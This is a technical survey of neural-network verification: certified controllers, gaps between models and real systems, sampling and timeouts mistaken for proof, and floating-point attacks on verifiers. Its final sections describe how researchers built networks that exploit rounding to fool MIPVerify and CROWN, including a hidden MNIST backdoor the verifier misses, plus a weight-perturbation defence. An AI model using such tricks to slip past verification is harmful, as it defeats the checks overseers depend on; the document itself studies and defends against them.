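The failure comes from the hold. For a linear system whose controller reacts continuously, convergence of the Euler model implies convergence of the real system for any step size h. Each mode grows at some complex rate λ, the Euler model multiplies it by 1 + hλ at each step, and |1 + hλ| < 1 only if the real part of λ is negative. But the Euler formula is the same with and without a hold, so its convergence proves convergence only for the continuous controller, which nobody can build. For nonlinear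 systems, the implication can fail even without a hold. For dx/dt = −x(x − 1)(x − 2), an Euler step of half a second takes x = 3 to the equilibrium at 0, while the real system converges to 2.

The example proves that a certified controller can diverge because of its hold. It gives no reason to think that the published controllers do, because the two factors in the table nearly agree at the 0.05-second step that Shi and colleagues use for most systems.

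A verifier can also model the hold directly. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) computes sets guaranteed to contain every possible state. At the start of each interval, it encloses all the commands the neural controller could give for the current set of states. It then encloses the continuous motion over the interval with the command fixed. In the example above, any sound enclosure would widen from [−1, 1] to at least [−1.58, 1.58] in the first second, so the verifier would not accept the false claim of convergence.

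### A network in place of the equations

Mixed-integer programming solves problems that combine linear constraints with yes-or-no choices, so it suits ReLU networks, whose units are either on or off. Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021) use it in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* to search a box of states for the one that most violates the Lyapunov conditions. If the largest violation is zero, the conditions hold throughout the box.

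This search is exact only for piecewise-linear functions, so, as Yang and colleagues point out, someone first has to approximate the original dynamics with one. One way is to replace a curve with straight segments. For sin θ with a breakpoint every 0.1 radians, the error is at most 0.1²/8, or 0.00125. In Shi and colleagues' pendulum, that changes the velocity by at most about 0.0012 radians per second in each step. The error is small, but near the upright position it makes the modelled pendulum slightly easier to balance than the real one, because the segments lie closer to zero than the curve and so weaken the modelled gravity.

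Dai and colleagues instead fit a network to the dynamics. For the pendulum, they simulated many pairs of states and commands with the standard equations of motion and trained the network on the results. They added a correction that makes the network's equilibrium exact. The mean squared error was around 10⁻⁶ for most systems and around 10⁻⁴ for a three-dimensional quadrotor with 12 state variables. Fitting that quadrotor better would have needed a network too large for the solver.

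A stability certificate proved for a fitted model can be false for the real system even when the model's mean error is small. Suppose the real system multiplies x by 1.01 at each step, and the fitted network multiplies it by 0.99. Both have an equilibrium at 0. For states spread evenly between −0.1 and 0.1, the mean squared error of the network's one-step prediction is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶. V = x² decreases at every step of the network model, even though the real state moves away from 0.

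Dai and colleagues tested their certificates on the original equations. For the pendulum, every simulated trajectory they show converged, and V fell throughout. For the three-dimensional quadrotor, V always fell along trajectories of the fitted network but could rise under the original equations, so it is not a Lyapunov function for them. The quadrotor still reached its hovering position in every simulation, so the stability claim may be true even though the certificate does not prove it. Dai and colleagues compare this to the common practice of designing a controller for a linear approximation, where the quadratic Lyapunov function can also rise on the full system.

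In 10,000 simulations of a two-dimensional quadrotor with the original equations, the neural controller succeeded from 9,996 starting states and a standard linear controller from 8,078. The four failures don't refute the certificate, because the starting states came from a box with about twice the volume of the one in which the conditions had passed. In a separate test on two slices of the state space, the neural controller failed only from starting states outside the verified box. These results are good evidence for the controller, but they don't repair the proof, because 10,000 points in six dimensions leave most of the region untested.

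The same substitution appears in a standard benchmark. *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024) includes LSNC, a benchmark from the α,β-CROWN team in which verifiers check Lyapunov conditions for a two-dimensional quadrotor. Its models include the nonlinear operations in the quadrotor's dynamics. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) introduced LSNC-ReLU, from the same team. It replaces those operations with a shallow ReLU network that the team trained to approximate the dynamics, so a tool doesn't have to support sines and cosines. The controller and the Lyapunov function come from Shi and colleagues' training method. Each problem concerns a random ring of states where c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

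A proof for one of these problems covers a single step of the network model from every state in one ring. States closer to the equilibrium or further out need their own proofs, and proofs for several rings cover a whole sublevel set only if the rings leave no gaps. These proofs don't carry over to the quadrotor's equations without a bound on the fitting error, and the VNN-COMP 2025 description of the benchmark doesn't give one. The missing bound doesn't affect comparisons between verifiers, because whether the property holds for the network doesn't depend on how closely the network resembles a quadrotor. However, the benchmark's name makes it easy to mistake a solved problem for a proof about the quadrotor itself.

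### Exact knowledge of the state

Yang and colleagues avoid the fitted network by extending α,β-CROWN to handle trigonometric functions. Their theorem still concerns a discrete-time plant (the system under control) and makes strong assumptions about sensing. In the simpler setting, it assumes that the controller knows the state exactly.

In the harder setting, output feedback, the controller receives only a sensor output, such as the pendulum's angle or six lidar distances. A neural observer estimates the rest of the state. It predicts the next state with the same equations as the plant and corrects the prediction using the difference between the actual and expected sensor outputs. Yang and colleagues allow for uncertainty only in the initial conditions. The initial estimate may be wrong, but they assume that every later sensor reading and the observer's copy of the dynamics are exact.

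For the quadrotor with lidar, the box allows an initial error of up to 0.1π radians, or 18 degrees, in the estimated tilt. The certified region is much smaller, with a volume that Shi and colleagues put at 6.7 × 10⁻⁹, against roughly 0.001 for the box. A certificate for this system proves that the observer recovers from a wrong initial estimate within that region, but it doesn't cover small errors in every lidar reading.

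A system that moves from x to 2x + u, with u equal to −1.5 times the measured state, shows the effect of such errors. With exact measurements, x halves at each step and V = x² is a valid certificate. The certificate stays the same if the measurements are biased or late, but the system behaves differently. If the sensor always reads 0.01 too high, x settles at −0.03 instead of 0, so the convergence claim is false, although an error of 0.03 would be acceptable for many purposes. If every reading is accurate but arrives one step late, the state oscillates and grows by about 22% per step on average, so the system diverges.

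Some methods model random disturbances. *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (Su, De Sterck and Liu, 2025) adds noise to the dynamics and replaces the rate of change of the Lyapunov function V with its expected value, which includes an extra term for the noise. If that expected rate is negative everywhere in the set V < c except at the equilibrium, a trajectory from x₀ stays in the set and converges to the equilibrium with probability at least 1 − V(x₀)/c.

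This guarantee gives a probability of 90% only for starting states where V is below a tenth of c. For a quadratic V, those states make up 10% of the set's volume in two dimensions and 0.1% in six.

Su and colleagues also assume that the noise disappears at the equilibrium, which is essential for convergence. For example, if dx/dt = −x has constant random noise of strength s added to it, and V = x², then the expected rate of change of V is −2x² + s². This is positive close to 0, so the noise keeps pushing the state away from the equilibrium. Sensor noise usually persists at the equilibrium too, because the measurements still contain errors when the drone stops moving.

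### Building the error into the certificate

A bound on the model error can turn a proof about the model into a proof about the real system. Write f for the real system and g for the model, both with the controller included, and suppose that:

- f(x) and g(x) differ by at most ε for every state x in the region;
- V changes by at most L times the distance between two states.

Then V(f(x)) ≤ V(g(x)) + Lε. So the verifier can check a stricter condition on the model,

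V(g(x)) + Lε ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

and conclude that V falls by the required fraction on the real system. The model's next state must also lie at least ε inside the box, so that the real one can't land outside it. In continuous time, the corresponding condition is ∇V(x) · g(x) + ε‖∇V(x)‖ < 0, where f and g now stand for rates of change.

The stricter condition always fails near the equilibrium, where V(x) shrinks to zero but Lε does not. If the model satisfies the ordinary condition V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), V on the real system still eventually settles at or below Lε/κ, provided that this level lies within the certified set. For a model that multiplies x by 0.9, with V = |x| and ε = 0.01, the state ends up within 0.1 of the equilibrium, ten times the model error. This bound cannot be improved, because a real system that sends x to 0.9x + 0.01 converges to 0.1.

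The error bound also shrinks the region that can be certified at its outer edge. For example, the model g(x) = 0.5x + 0.5x³ converges to 0 from every state between −1 and 1. With an error of up to ε, the distance from 0 is sure to shrink only where 0.5(|x| − |x|³) > ε, which excludes states near −1 and 1.

| Bound on model error | Certified starting states | Final distance from 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | \|x\| < 1 | 0 |
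| 0.05 | \|x\| ≤ 0.945 | about 0.10 |
| 0.15 | \|x\| ≤ 0.786 | about 0.34 |
| 0.20 | none | no guarantee |

An error bound that shrinks with the distance from the equilibrium gives a stronger guarantee. If the error is at most c‖x‖ and V(x) is at least a‖x‖, the real system still converges to the equilibrium whenever Lc/a is less than κ. The earlier pair of systems, with factors of 1.01 and 0.99, correctly fails this test, because V = |x| gives κ = 0.01 and L = a = 1, but c is 0.02.

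The same inequality covers sensor errors. If a sensor error of size d changes the command by at most Kd, and that change shifts the next state by the same amount, then ε = Kd. In the sensor example, K = 1.5 and d = 0.01, so ε = 0.015. With κ = 0.5 and V = |x|, the final distance is at most 0.03, the value found above.

ε is difficult to obtain because it has to hold at the worst state, and a mean squared error over training data does not bound the error there. When the true equations are known, a verifier may be able to bound the difference between them and the network over the whole box. But a verifier that can handle the true equations could often check the certificate on them directly, as Yang and colleagues do for their discrete-time models.

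When the equations are unknown, one option is to measure the model's error at many points and assume a limit on how fast it can change between them. This limit has to be assumed because there are no equations to derive it from. If the error changes by at most 2 units per unit of distance, then on a grid with a spacing of 0.01, the error between points can exceed the worst measured error by at most 0.01. Covering a box two units wide with this grid takes about 200 points in one dimension and 64 trillion in six.

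*Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) learns the unknown dynamics with a network of 100 to 200 hidden neurons and the Lyapunov function with a network of only six, and uses dReal as the solver. Yang and colleagues list the regions over which different methods checked their conditions. For the pendulum, this method used a disc of radius 4, while *Neural Lyapunov Control*, which assumes known dynamics, used a radius of 6. For a vehicle following a path, the radii were 0.8 and 1.5, respectively. Uncertainty about the model could explain the smaller regions, but the methods also differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate its effect.

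An error bound on the dynamics does not cover changes in the surroundings. *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair* (Lv, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies obstacles that appear after deployment. The old barrier function may then be negative at states that have become unsafe, so the original proof no longer covers the current task. The paper's method keeps the old certificate where nothing has changed, builds a new one around the obstacle, and checks that trajectories can cross safely between the two regions. It succeeded in all tests, on four systems with five new obstacles, usually within tens of seconds, whereas retraining from scratch failed in most cases. The repaired proof still depends on a known discrete-time model and on a perception system that reports the obstacle correctly.

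## Sampled points, failed searches and timeouts taken as proof

When a sound solver returns UNSAT, no violation exists anywhere in the domain. Many checks in a learner–verifier pipeline don't give this guarantee. A script may test random states, use gradients to search for a violation, or stop a solver when its time runs out. A violation may still exist when such a check finds nothing, so a pipeline that counts this result as proof can accept a false certificate.

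Most of the evidence comes from what researchers have written about their own and each other's pipelines. It is good evidence of which checks they ran and what they claimed, but it seldom shows whether an unproved certificate was false.

### What clean samples establish

A certificate's condition can be written as c(x) ≤ 0, where a positive c(x) is a violation. According to the survey *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (2022), even an average violation of zero over the training samples gives only "statistical evidence of validity".

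The strength of that evidence depends on the number of samples. Suppose N fresh states drawn uniformly at random from the box include no violation. If violations fill a fraction p of the box, the chance of missing all of them is (1 − p)ᴺ. This falls below 5% once p exceeds about 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. At 95% confidence, the violating fraction is therefore below 3/N. More samples lower this limit, but no finite number brings it to zero.

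In several dimensions, a region can be wide even if it fills only a tiny fraction of the volume. The last two columns give the width, as a share of the box's width, of a single square or cube that would fill the whole permitted fraction.

| Clean samples | Violating fraction below | Width in 2 dimensions | Width in 6 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 1.7% | 26% |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 0.55% | 18% |
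| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 0.17% | 12% |

In one of the survey's examples, a network learned a barrier function for a satellite with six state variables from 100,000 sampled states. The 3/N rule does not apply to those states, because training adjusted the network to remove violations at those points. The rule would need new samples drawn after training. Even with 100,000 new samples and no violation among them, the barrier function could still fail throughout a cube 18% as wide as the box.

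Repeated testing weakens the rule further. Suppose a pipeline draws N new samples for each candidate and stops at the first batch with no violations. A candidate with a violating fraction of 3/N passes about 5% of the time. If the learner produces 20 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%. Dividing the 5% among the 20 attempts corrects for this and raises the limit on the violating fraction to only about 6/N.

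The volume of a violating region is also a poor guide to how much the violation matters. Take six independent copies of the earlier unstable system, dx/dt = 0.0001x − x³, and let V be the sum of the six squares. V can rise only within about 0.025 of the origin. That region fills less than two parts in 100 billion of the box from −1 to 1 in each variable, so a million random samples would almost certainly miss it. Yet almost every trajectory converges to a point where each variable is 0.01 or −0.01, rather than to the origin.

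### When a grid becomes a proof

The grid argument used earlier to bound a model's error can also turn samples of c into a proof. If c has Lipschitz constant L, it changes by at most L per unit of distance. The box is divided into cells, and c is evaluated at the centre of each. If every point in a cell lies within r of the centre, c is at most c(centre) + Lr anywhere in the cell. So if c(centre) ≤ −Lr in every cell, c is never positive and the condition holds throughout the box.

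If L is 10 and c has a margin of 0.01 at every centre, r can be at most 0.001, so each cell is 0.002 wide. The interval from −1 to 1 then needs 1,000 cells, and a six-dimensional box needs 10¹⁸. At a billion evaluations per second, the check would take about 32 years.

That count uses the largest difference in any one coordinate as the distance. If L is defined for straight-line distance instead, the corners of a six-dimensional cell are √6 times too far from the grid point at its centre, and the grid needs 216 times as many cells. The survey gives the rule for grid points 2τ apart with a margin of Lτ, and requires only "an appropriate norm". Combining that margin with a straight-line Lipschitz constant would leave the points furthest from the grid points unproved.

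An adaptive grid saves work by using large cells where the margin is large. It doesn't help near an equilibrium, where the margin vanishes, so a grid proof of stability usually needs linearisation or a similar argument there.

The grid argument also needs a true upper bound on L. The steepest slope between sampled points can be smaller than L, because the samples may miss a steeper part of the function. Suppose c equals −0.01 on the interval from −1 to 1, except for a spike 0.0002 wide that rises to 0.01. A network with three ReLUs can represent this function. A thousand random samples miss the spike about 90% of the time. Every sampled slope is then zero, so the estimate of L is zero even after it is multiplied by a safety factor, and any grid appears to prove the condition.

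The true constant is 200, which would require cells no wider than 0.0001. At least one centre would then land inside the spike, and the check would correctly fail. Gradient searches are also unlikely to find the spike, because the function is flat everywhere else. Benchmark designers have deliberately trained networks with violations that such searches miss.

A sound alternative is to compute a bound from the network's weights, for instance by multiplying the layers' norms. This bound can be very loose. For the earlier network that adds ReLU(x) to ReLU(−x), it is 2, although the output never changes faster than 1. In six dimensions, doubling L multiplies the number of cells by 64.

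### What published pipelines checked and claimed

Researchers had a practical reason to rely on samples. The survey reports a mixed-integer method that worked on certificate networks of 16 neurons, and methods based on solvers such as dReal that handled up to 30. The satellite's barrier network is much larger, with two hidden layers of 256 neurons each.

Some papers openly presented their certificates as tested rather than proved. *Safe Nonlinear Control Using Robust Neural Lyapunov-Barrier Functions* (Dawson, Qin and colleagues, 2021) reports that its conditions hold in the "vast majority" of the state space and that its controllers succeed in simulation. It states that it does not claim exhaustive verification, and it calls scalable verification an open problem.

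They also point to research on "almost Lyapunov" functions, which shows that a system can be stable even if the conditions fail in places. That research doesn't justify accepting every certificate with a small violating region. In the six-variable example, the violations fill almost none of the box and the equilibrium is still unstable, so a theorem that allows small violations needs further assumptions or a weaker conclusion.

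Other papers supported their claim of proof with a solver. Chang and colleagues call a system provably stable once dReal finds no counterexample. dReal searches exhaustively outside an excluded ball around the equilibrium, so it does prove the conditions there. Anyone who copied the design but replaced dReal with random sampling could make the same claim without proving anything.

Later pipelines also use quick searches, but only to guide training. DITL, introduced in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems* (Wu, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023), looks for counterexamples with gradients and calls its mixed-integer verifier only when that fails. It finishes only when the verifier has proved the conditions. Yang and colleagues train until a gradient search finds no more violations and then run α,β-CROWN. For the quadrotor with lidar, that final verification took 8.9 hours, which a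 less careful pipeline could save by skipping it.

Wu and colleagues describe DITL as the first automated method to return a provably stable controller for their aircraft model. Their verifier was exhaustive, but only over the incomplete region described earlier.

Control papers that checked only samples and presented the result as a proof are harder to find. Yang and colleagues name four papers, including the one by Dawson and colleagues, that use samples to guide training and provide no formal guarantees. Wu and colleagues list two papers with only probabilistic guarantees and two with none. Neither group accuses these papers of claiming more than their methods deliver.

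The classifications also disagree about one paper, published in 2018 by Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause. Wu and colleagues put it among those with probabilistic guarantees, while the survey cites it as an example of a deterministic proof on a grid. They could be describing different parts of the method. A grid check is deterministic, but the overall guarantee may still depend on a model or a constant estimated from data.

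Program verification offers a clearer example of samples being taken as proof. *Quokka* (Wei, Sun and colleagues, 2025) criticises how Pei and colleagues (2023) judged loop invariants proposed by language models. The 2023 evaluation compared each proposal with the output of Daikon, a tool that runs a program and reports properties that held in every run it observed. Such a property can still fail in another run, so a false invariant could count as correct. The comparison could also reject a correct invariant because it was written differently, for example as a > 0 instead of a ≥ 1, which are equivalent for integers. These mistakes would affect the models' scores, but nobody was using the scores to certify a program.

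The survey suggests that an unproved certificate can still be used to monitor the system as it runs. If V stops decreasing or a barrier condition fails, the system switches to a fail-safe mode. The monitor detects a violation only after it happens, so this works only if the fail-safe mode can still recover from that state.

### Sampled answers that look like proofs

SobolBox, a tool in the 2026 neural network verification competition, returns UNSAT on the basis of samples. Ladner and colleagues reproduce its developer's description. It works as follows:

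1. SobolBox spreads test inputs evenly over the allowed region with a Sobol sequence and checks whether any of them is a counterexample.
2. If none is, it starts from the inputs with the most extreme outputs and uses two optimisation methods to push those outputs further.
3. It searches around the resulting points for nearby counterexamples.
4. It takes the range of outputs found so far and asks the solver Z3 whether that range excludes a violation. If so, it returns UNSAT.

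Unlike bound propagation, SobolBox may compute a range that is too narrow. In the spike example, if every sample misses the spike, the optimisers have no slope to follow. The computed range is then the single value −0.01, and the tool would return UNSAT even though a violation exists.

The developer calls such answers "high-confidence but unsound". For networks with binary inputs and outputs, SobolBox uses a different search and never returns UNSAT, because a random search can't prove that a property holds everywhere. The same reasoning applies to continuous inputs, for which the tool does return UNSAT.

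The warning appears only in the description, so a script that calls SobolBox receives the same word that α,β-CROWN returns after a complete proof. This matters for learned certificates too, because SobolBox entered cersyve, a benchmark of neural certificates for control systems.

The competition's scoring can reward confident guesses. A correct answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and an unknown result, a timeout or an error scores 0. Guessing UNSAT therefore raises the expected score if the guess is right more than 93.75% of the time. That may be sensible for a contest, but it can reward certificates that have a 6% chance of being false and so are not proofs.

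NNV, another entrant, mostly uses sound methods. It first simulates a fixed number of inputs and, if it finds no counterexample, computes a set containing every possible output. For larger networks it also offers conformal prediction, which its developers say can provide only probabilistic guarantees. In the simplest version, N + 1 inputs come independently from the same distribution, so by symmetry the last one has at most a 1 in N + 1 chance of producing the strictly largest output. With 999 samples, a new input from that distribution has at most a 0.1% chance of producing a larger output than all of them. This doesn't limit how large that output could be, and it doesn't apply to an input that an adversary chooses. n2v, NNV's successor in Python, offers a similar option.

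The competition has no separate answer for "probably holds", so a tool with only a probabilistic guarantee must return either UNSAT, which overstates the guarantee, or unknown. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entrant, takes the safer approach. It searches for a counterexample with gradients, then tries to prove the property with bound propagation, and returns unknown if both fail.

### Timeouts, crashes and empty lists

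A solver can also return "unknown", exceed its time limit, run out of memory or crash. Whether the pipeline then treats the certificate as unproved depends on a few lines of script, and there are several ways to get them wrong:

- The script accepts a certificate whenever the answer is not SAT. An unknown result, a timeout and a crash all pass this test.
- The solver crashes before it writes a result, and the script reads an UNSAT left in the file by the previous run.
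- The script divides a box into 1,000 pieces and counts the violations. Three pieces time out, the count is zero, and the script reports success.
- A language model changes the format of its answer, so the script extracts no conditions from it. In Python, the built-in test for whether every item in a list is true returns "true" for an empty list. The script then reports that it has verified every condition.

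The last mistake resembles a vacuous certificate, except that the script gives the solver nothing to check, so the solver never runs. A script would avoid all four mistakes if it deleted old results first and then required the expected number of conditions, with an explicit UNSAT for each.

The learner–verifier loop makes these mistakes more dangerous. If a timeout counts as success, the learner can pass with an invalid certificate that is too hard for the solver to check. A learner rewarded for each accepted certificate could therefore drift towards large, complicated networks.

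This is a known hazard, but neither Wei and colleagues nor Yang and colleagues describe a published certificate that a pipeline accepted because of a timeout. Yang and colleagues mention reports of errors and reproducibility problems in Chang and colleagues' work, but don't attribute them to a misread verdict. The lack of a documented case is only weak evidence that the mistake is rare, because a script that makes it prints the same success message as one that doesn't.

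### How Quokka handles inconclusive answers

Quokka is a framework that uses language models to speed up program verification. A model proposes one invariant for a program, and the verifier, UAutomizer, answers two questions about it in parallel:

- Does the invariant hold in every execution?
- Does the program's original claim hold if the verifier assumes the invariant?

In Wei and colleagues' example, the claim is that a variable x never equals 700. The invariant "x leaves remainder 3 when divided by 7" is enough to prove this, because 700 leaves remainder 0.

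Each question has three possible answers: proved, refuted or unknown. A timeout counts as unknown. Quokka combines the answers according to fixed rules, which give the following results:

| | Claim proved, assuming the invariant | Claim refuted, assuming the invariant | Claim unknown, assuming the invariant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Invariant proved** | Proved | Refuted | Unknown |
| **Invariant refuted** | Unknown | Refuted | Unknown |
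| **Invariant unknown** | Unknown | Refuted | Unknown |

Only one of the nine combinations proves the claim. The middle column is sound even when the invariant is false, because assuming the invariant can only remove executions, so any violation that remains is also a violation in the original program. Wei and colleagues prove that every conclusive result from these rules is correct as long as UAutomizer's conclusive answers are correct.

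If the first question timed out for the invariant "false", discussed earlier, and a script treated the timeout as success, the pipeline could prove almost anything. Under Quokka's rules, such a timeout makes the result unknown.

Quokka also rejects proposals that contain operations such as x = 3 or x++, which would change the program's variables. Without this filter, the verifier might prove a claim about a different program.

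Timeouts were common in Wei and colleagues' experiments. They classified 546 cases in which an invariant from the language model GPT-5.2 failed to speed up verification, and the verifier refuted the invariant in only 56 of them. In the other 490, at least one of the two questions timed out, so a script that counted timeouts as success could have reported proofs in up to 490 cases where none had been completed.

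Wei and colleagues also examined 50 timeouts by hand. The invariant was wrong in 7, and in 6 others it was correct but the program's original claim was false. Accepting timeouts as proof could therefore have certified something false in 13 of the 50. The most common problem, found in 19 cases, was that the invariant merely repeated the claim and so made the proof no easier.

A timeout is not evidence that an invariant is false either. In one program, the variables c and y both start at 0 and increase by 1 on every pass through the loop. The model proposed the invariant c = y, which takes one line to prove by induction, but the verifier timed out.

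## Attack experiments on floating-point errors in verifiers

A solver can return UNSAT and still be wrong because computers round numbers. Most neural network verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but a running network uses rounded arithmetic. Several research groups have built inputs and networks that exploit this difference, so that the verifier proves a claim that the running network violates.

One successful attack proves that a verifier is unsound. But the attackers chose inputs to make the verifier fail, so their success rates don't estimate how often it fails on ordinary cases.

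### How rounding changes a network's output

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, or about seven decimal digits. Near 10⁸, neighbouring 32-bit numbers are 8 apart, so 10⁸ + 1 rounds back to 10⁸ and (10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸ gives 0. Subtracting first, as in (10⁸ − 10⁸) + 1, gives the correct answer, 1. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding 1 begins to have no effect at about 9 × 10¹⁵.

Each unit in a network adds up many products, so its output can depend on the order of the additions. The numbers 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1 add up to 2, but 32-bit arithmetic can give three different results:

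| Order of addition | Result |
|---|---|
| Large numbers first: (10⁸ − 10⁸) + (1 + 1) | 2 |
| Left to right: ((10⁸ + 1) − 10⁸) + 1 | 1 |
| In pairs: (10⁸ + 1) + (−10⁸ + 1) | 0 |

The hardware and software usually determine the order of additions. A graphics processor (GPU) runs many additions at once and combines the partial sums. *TAO* (2025), which proposes a way to check neural network computations run by someone else, says results also differ because several operations are merged into one and because of how parallel work is scheduled. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) compared five ways to compute the same image-processing layer in the PyTorch software library and found different patterns of error after a single layer. One of the five, the Winograd algorithm, rearranges the calculation to save time and has larger errors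 than the others.

### What a proof can claim

A claim about a network may be true in one arithmetic and false in another. The four-number sum gives examples:

- "The sum is above 1.5" is true over the real numbers but false on a machine that adds from left to right.
- "The sum is below 1.5" is false over the real numbers but true on that machine.
- "The sum is between 0 and 2" is true over the real numbers and for every order of addition in 32-bit arithmetic.

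A proof over the real numbers doesn't establish a claim about a particular implementation, and a proof for one implementation may not hold on different hardware. A user who can't control the implementation or hardware needs a claim that is true for every execution the deployment permits. Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* that parallel hardware may be able to carry out one long addition in exponentially many ways, and that the verifier would have to cover them all.

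Most current tools aim only to prove claims over the real numbers. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, lists α,β-CROWN and nnenum among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic both in the network and in their own calculations. Because those calculations also round, such a tool may report a proof of a claim that is false even over the real numbers.

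A software verifier can instead analyse the code of one implementation, including its rounding. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) tests eight such tools on 912 problems. When the tools ran without models of the mathematical library functions, ESBMC gave no wrong answers but solved only 162 problems, while PeSCo reported 10 false properties as true. According to Murray, the largest network in that benchmark has about 170,000 parameters, which is small by current standards.

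The 2026 verification competition settles disputes over counterexamples by running the network in one fixed software environment. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this can't settle borderline cases for other implementations.

### Inputs at the edge of a proof

Jia and Rinard attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, meaning that given enough time it should either prove a property or find a counterexample. MIPVerify turns the network into a mixed-integer problem and passes it to Gurobi, a commercial solver that calculates in 64-bit arithmetic. The property was robustness, which requires the network to assign the same class to every image whose pixels each differ from the original by at most ε.

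The attack relies on the network's lead, the score of the correct class minus the highest score of any other class. Jia and Rinard prove that if a continuous network is robust at one image and doesn't assign every image to the same class, then there is an image for which the smallest lead within distance ε is positive but as close to zero as desired. This is because the smallest lead changes continuously between a robust image and a misclassified one, so it takes every value in between. An exact verifier correctly certifies such an image as robust, but a rounding error larger than the lead can change the class.

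The attack finds these images in three steps:

1. Darken a test image until MIPVerify still calls it robust but rejects a slightly darker version. The search continues until the two brightness factors differ by less than 10⁻⁷.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an image within distance ε of the darkened one where the lead is almost as small as possible.
3. Add random noise of up to 2 × 10⁻⁷ to patches of that image, keep the changes that reduce the lead, and repeat up to 1,000 times without leaving the permitted region.

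If the lead becomes negative, the running network misclassifies an image although MIPVerify had proved that no such image exists.

Jia and Rinard trained two small networks, one on MNIST's handwritten digits and the other on CIFAR-10's colour photographs. Pixel values ranged from 0 to 1, and ε was 0.1 for MNIST and 2/255 for CIFAR-10. They attacked 32 images from each dataset on all five implementations and succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

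| Implementation | MNIST successes (of 32) | CIFAR-10 successes (of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, PyTorch default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

Winograd produced 32 of the 82 successes, which fits its larger rounding errors.

The numerical gaps were mostly tiny. The attack succeeded in all 35 cases in which the lead after the second step was below 8.3 × 10⁻⁷, and in 18 of these the implementation misclassified the image before any noise was added. The largest lead that the noise overcame was 3.2 × 10⁻⁴. In some failed cases the lead was far too large for rounding to matter (up to 3.7), partly because MIPVerify had timed out during the search.

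These proofs are false, but they concern images that the attackers tuned to within a ten-millionth of the point where the proof fails. An ordinary photograph is unlikely to be that close by chance.

Jia and Rinard also tested CROWN, an incomplete verifier that uses bound propagation, which produces loose bounds. CROWN proved robustness for 29 of the 32 original MNIST images and for none of the darkened ones. Its loose bounds therefore protected it from this attack, though not by design.

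### Networks built to mislead a verifier

The protection disappears if the attacker can also design the network. Jia and Rinard built a small network with two output scores, one a constant 10⁻⁷ and the other from a ReLU u. They set the biases so that, over the real numbers, every earlier ReLU is always on and the input to u can reach 0 but never exceed it. u is then always 0, so the constant is always the higher score, and CROWN reports that the network is robust.

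The running network computes the layers one at a time and rounds after each step. The rounding errors can push u above 10⁻⁷ and change the class. Jia and Rinard found inputs that cause this in all five implementations. They add that an attacker could make the network look ordinary and magnify the rounding error by multiplying both scores by 10⁷ and limiting them to values between −2 and 2.

Zombori and colleagues obtained a much larger effect from a sum like the one in the earlier table. Their smallest network takes one number x between 0 and 1:

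- B(x) equals 1 for x up to 0.5 and then falls.
- C(x) = ReLU(ωB(x) − ω + 1), where ω is a huge number such as 10¹⁷.
- The network chooses one class if C is 1 and the other if C is 0.

For x up to 0.5, C should be ω − ω + 1 = 1. The running network adds the 1 last and computes C correctly. A solver that adds the 1 earlier loses it to rounding and computes C as 0 everywhere, so the network appears to always choose the same class.

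Zombori and colleagues tried 500 slopes for B, each with 17 values of ω from 2⁵⁴ to 2⁷⁰. They used MIPVerify to check whether any input was classified differently from x = 0.75. Such an input exists for all 8,500 combinations, but MIPVerify reported each time that none did, whether the solver was Gurobi, CPLEX or GLPK.

A weight of 10¹⁷ is easy to spot, so the disguised networks replace it with a product of ordinary weights spread over 20 or 50 layers. With 20 layers and ω = 2⁵⁴, a typical weight is only about 6.5. At this ω, 92% to 99% of the disguised networks misled MIPVerify with all three solvers, depending on the slope and number of layers. At every larger value tested, all of them did.

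They then used this switch to hide a backdoor in an MNIST classifier. If the top-left pixel is brighter than 0.05, the network adds one to the digit it would otherwise report. The robustness claim allowed each pixel to change by 0.1, so an attacker could trigger the backdoor in any test image. The true error rate under attack was therefore 100%, but MIPVerify reported 4.38%, the same as for the original classifier.

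Two standard searches for counterexamples exposed the backdoor, one on more than 30% of images and the other on more than 90%. A small design change, making the trigger a pattern of light and dark pixels in a 3 × 3 corner, reduced both success rates to below 3%, as on the original network.

#### The defence and its limits

Zombori and colleagues also tested a simple defence that changes every weight by a random relative amount of up to 10⁻⁹. With ω = 10¹⁷, the two large weights then differ by something like 10⁸ instead of cancelling, which makes the added 1 irrelevant. With a probability of about one half, the difference is negative, so the switch never turns on and the backdoor is disabled. Otherwise the switch still works, but the verifier can now detect it.

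In the small networks where the switch still worked, the defence exposed it every time with Gurobi. In the backdoored MNIST classifier, it depended on the size of the changes:

| Largest relative change to a weight | Test images on which MIPVerify found the backdoor |
|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 75.85% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 91.03% |
| 10⁻⁹ | 98.3% |

Changes of 10⁻⁹ left the classifier's accuracy at 98.11% and did not change any verification result on the original network. Zombori and colleagues suggest approving the altered network instead of the submitted one, so that the approval remains valid if the change has disabled the backdoor. But they designed the defence for this attack and expect other numerical attacks to be possible.

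#### Other verifiers and other environments

They also ran four other verifiers. No robustness claim in these tests was true, so "safe" was always a wrong answer.

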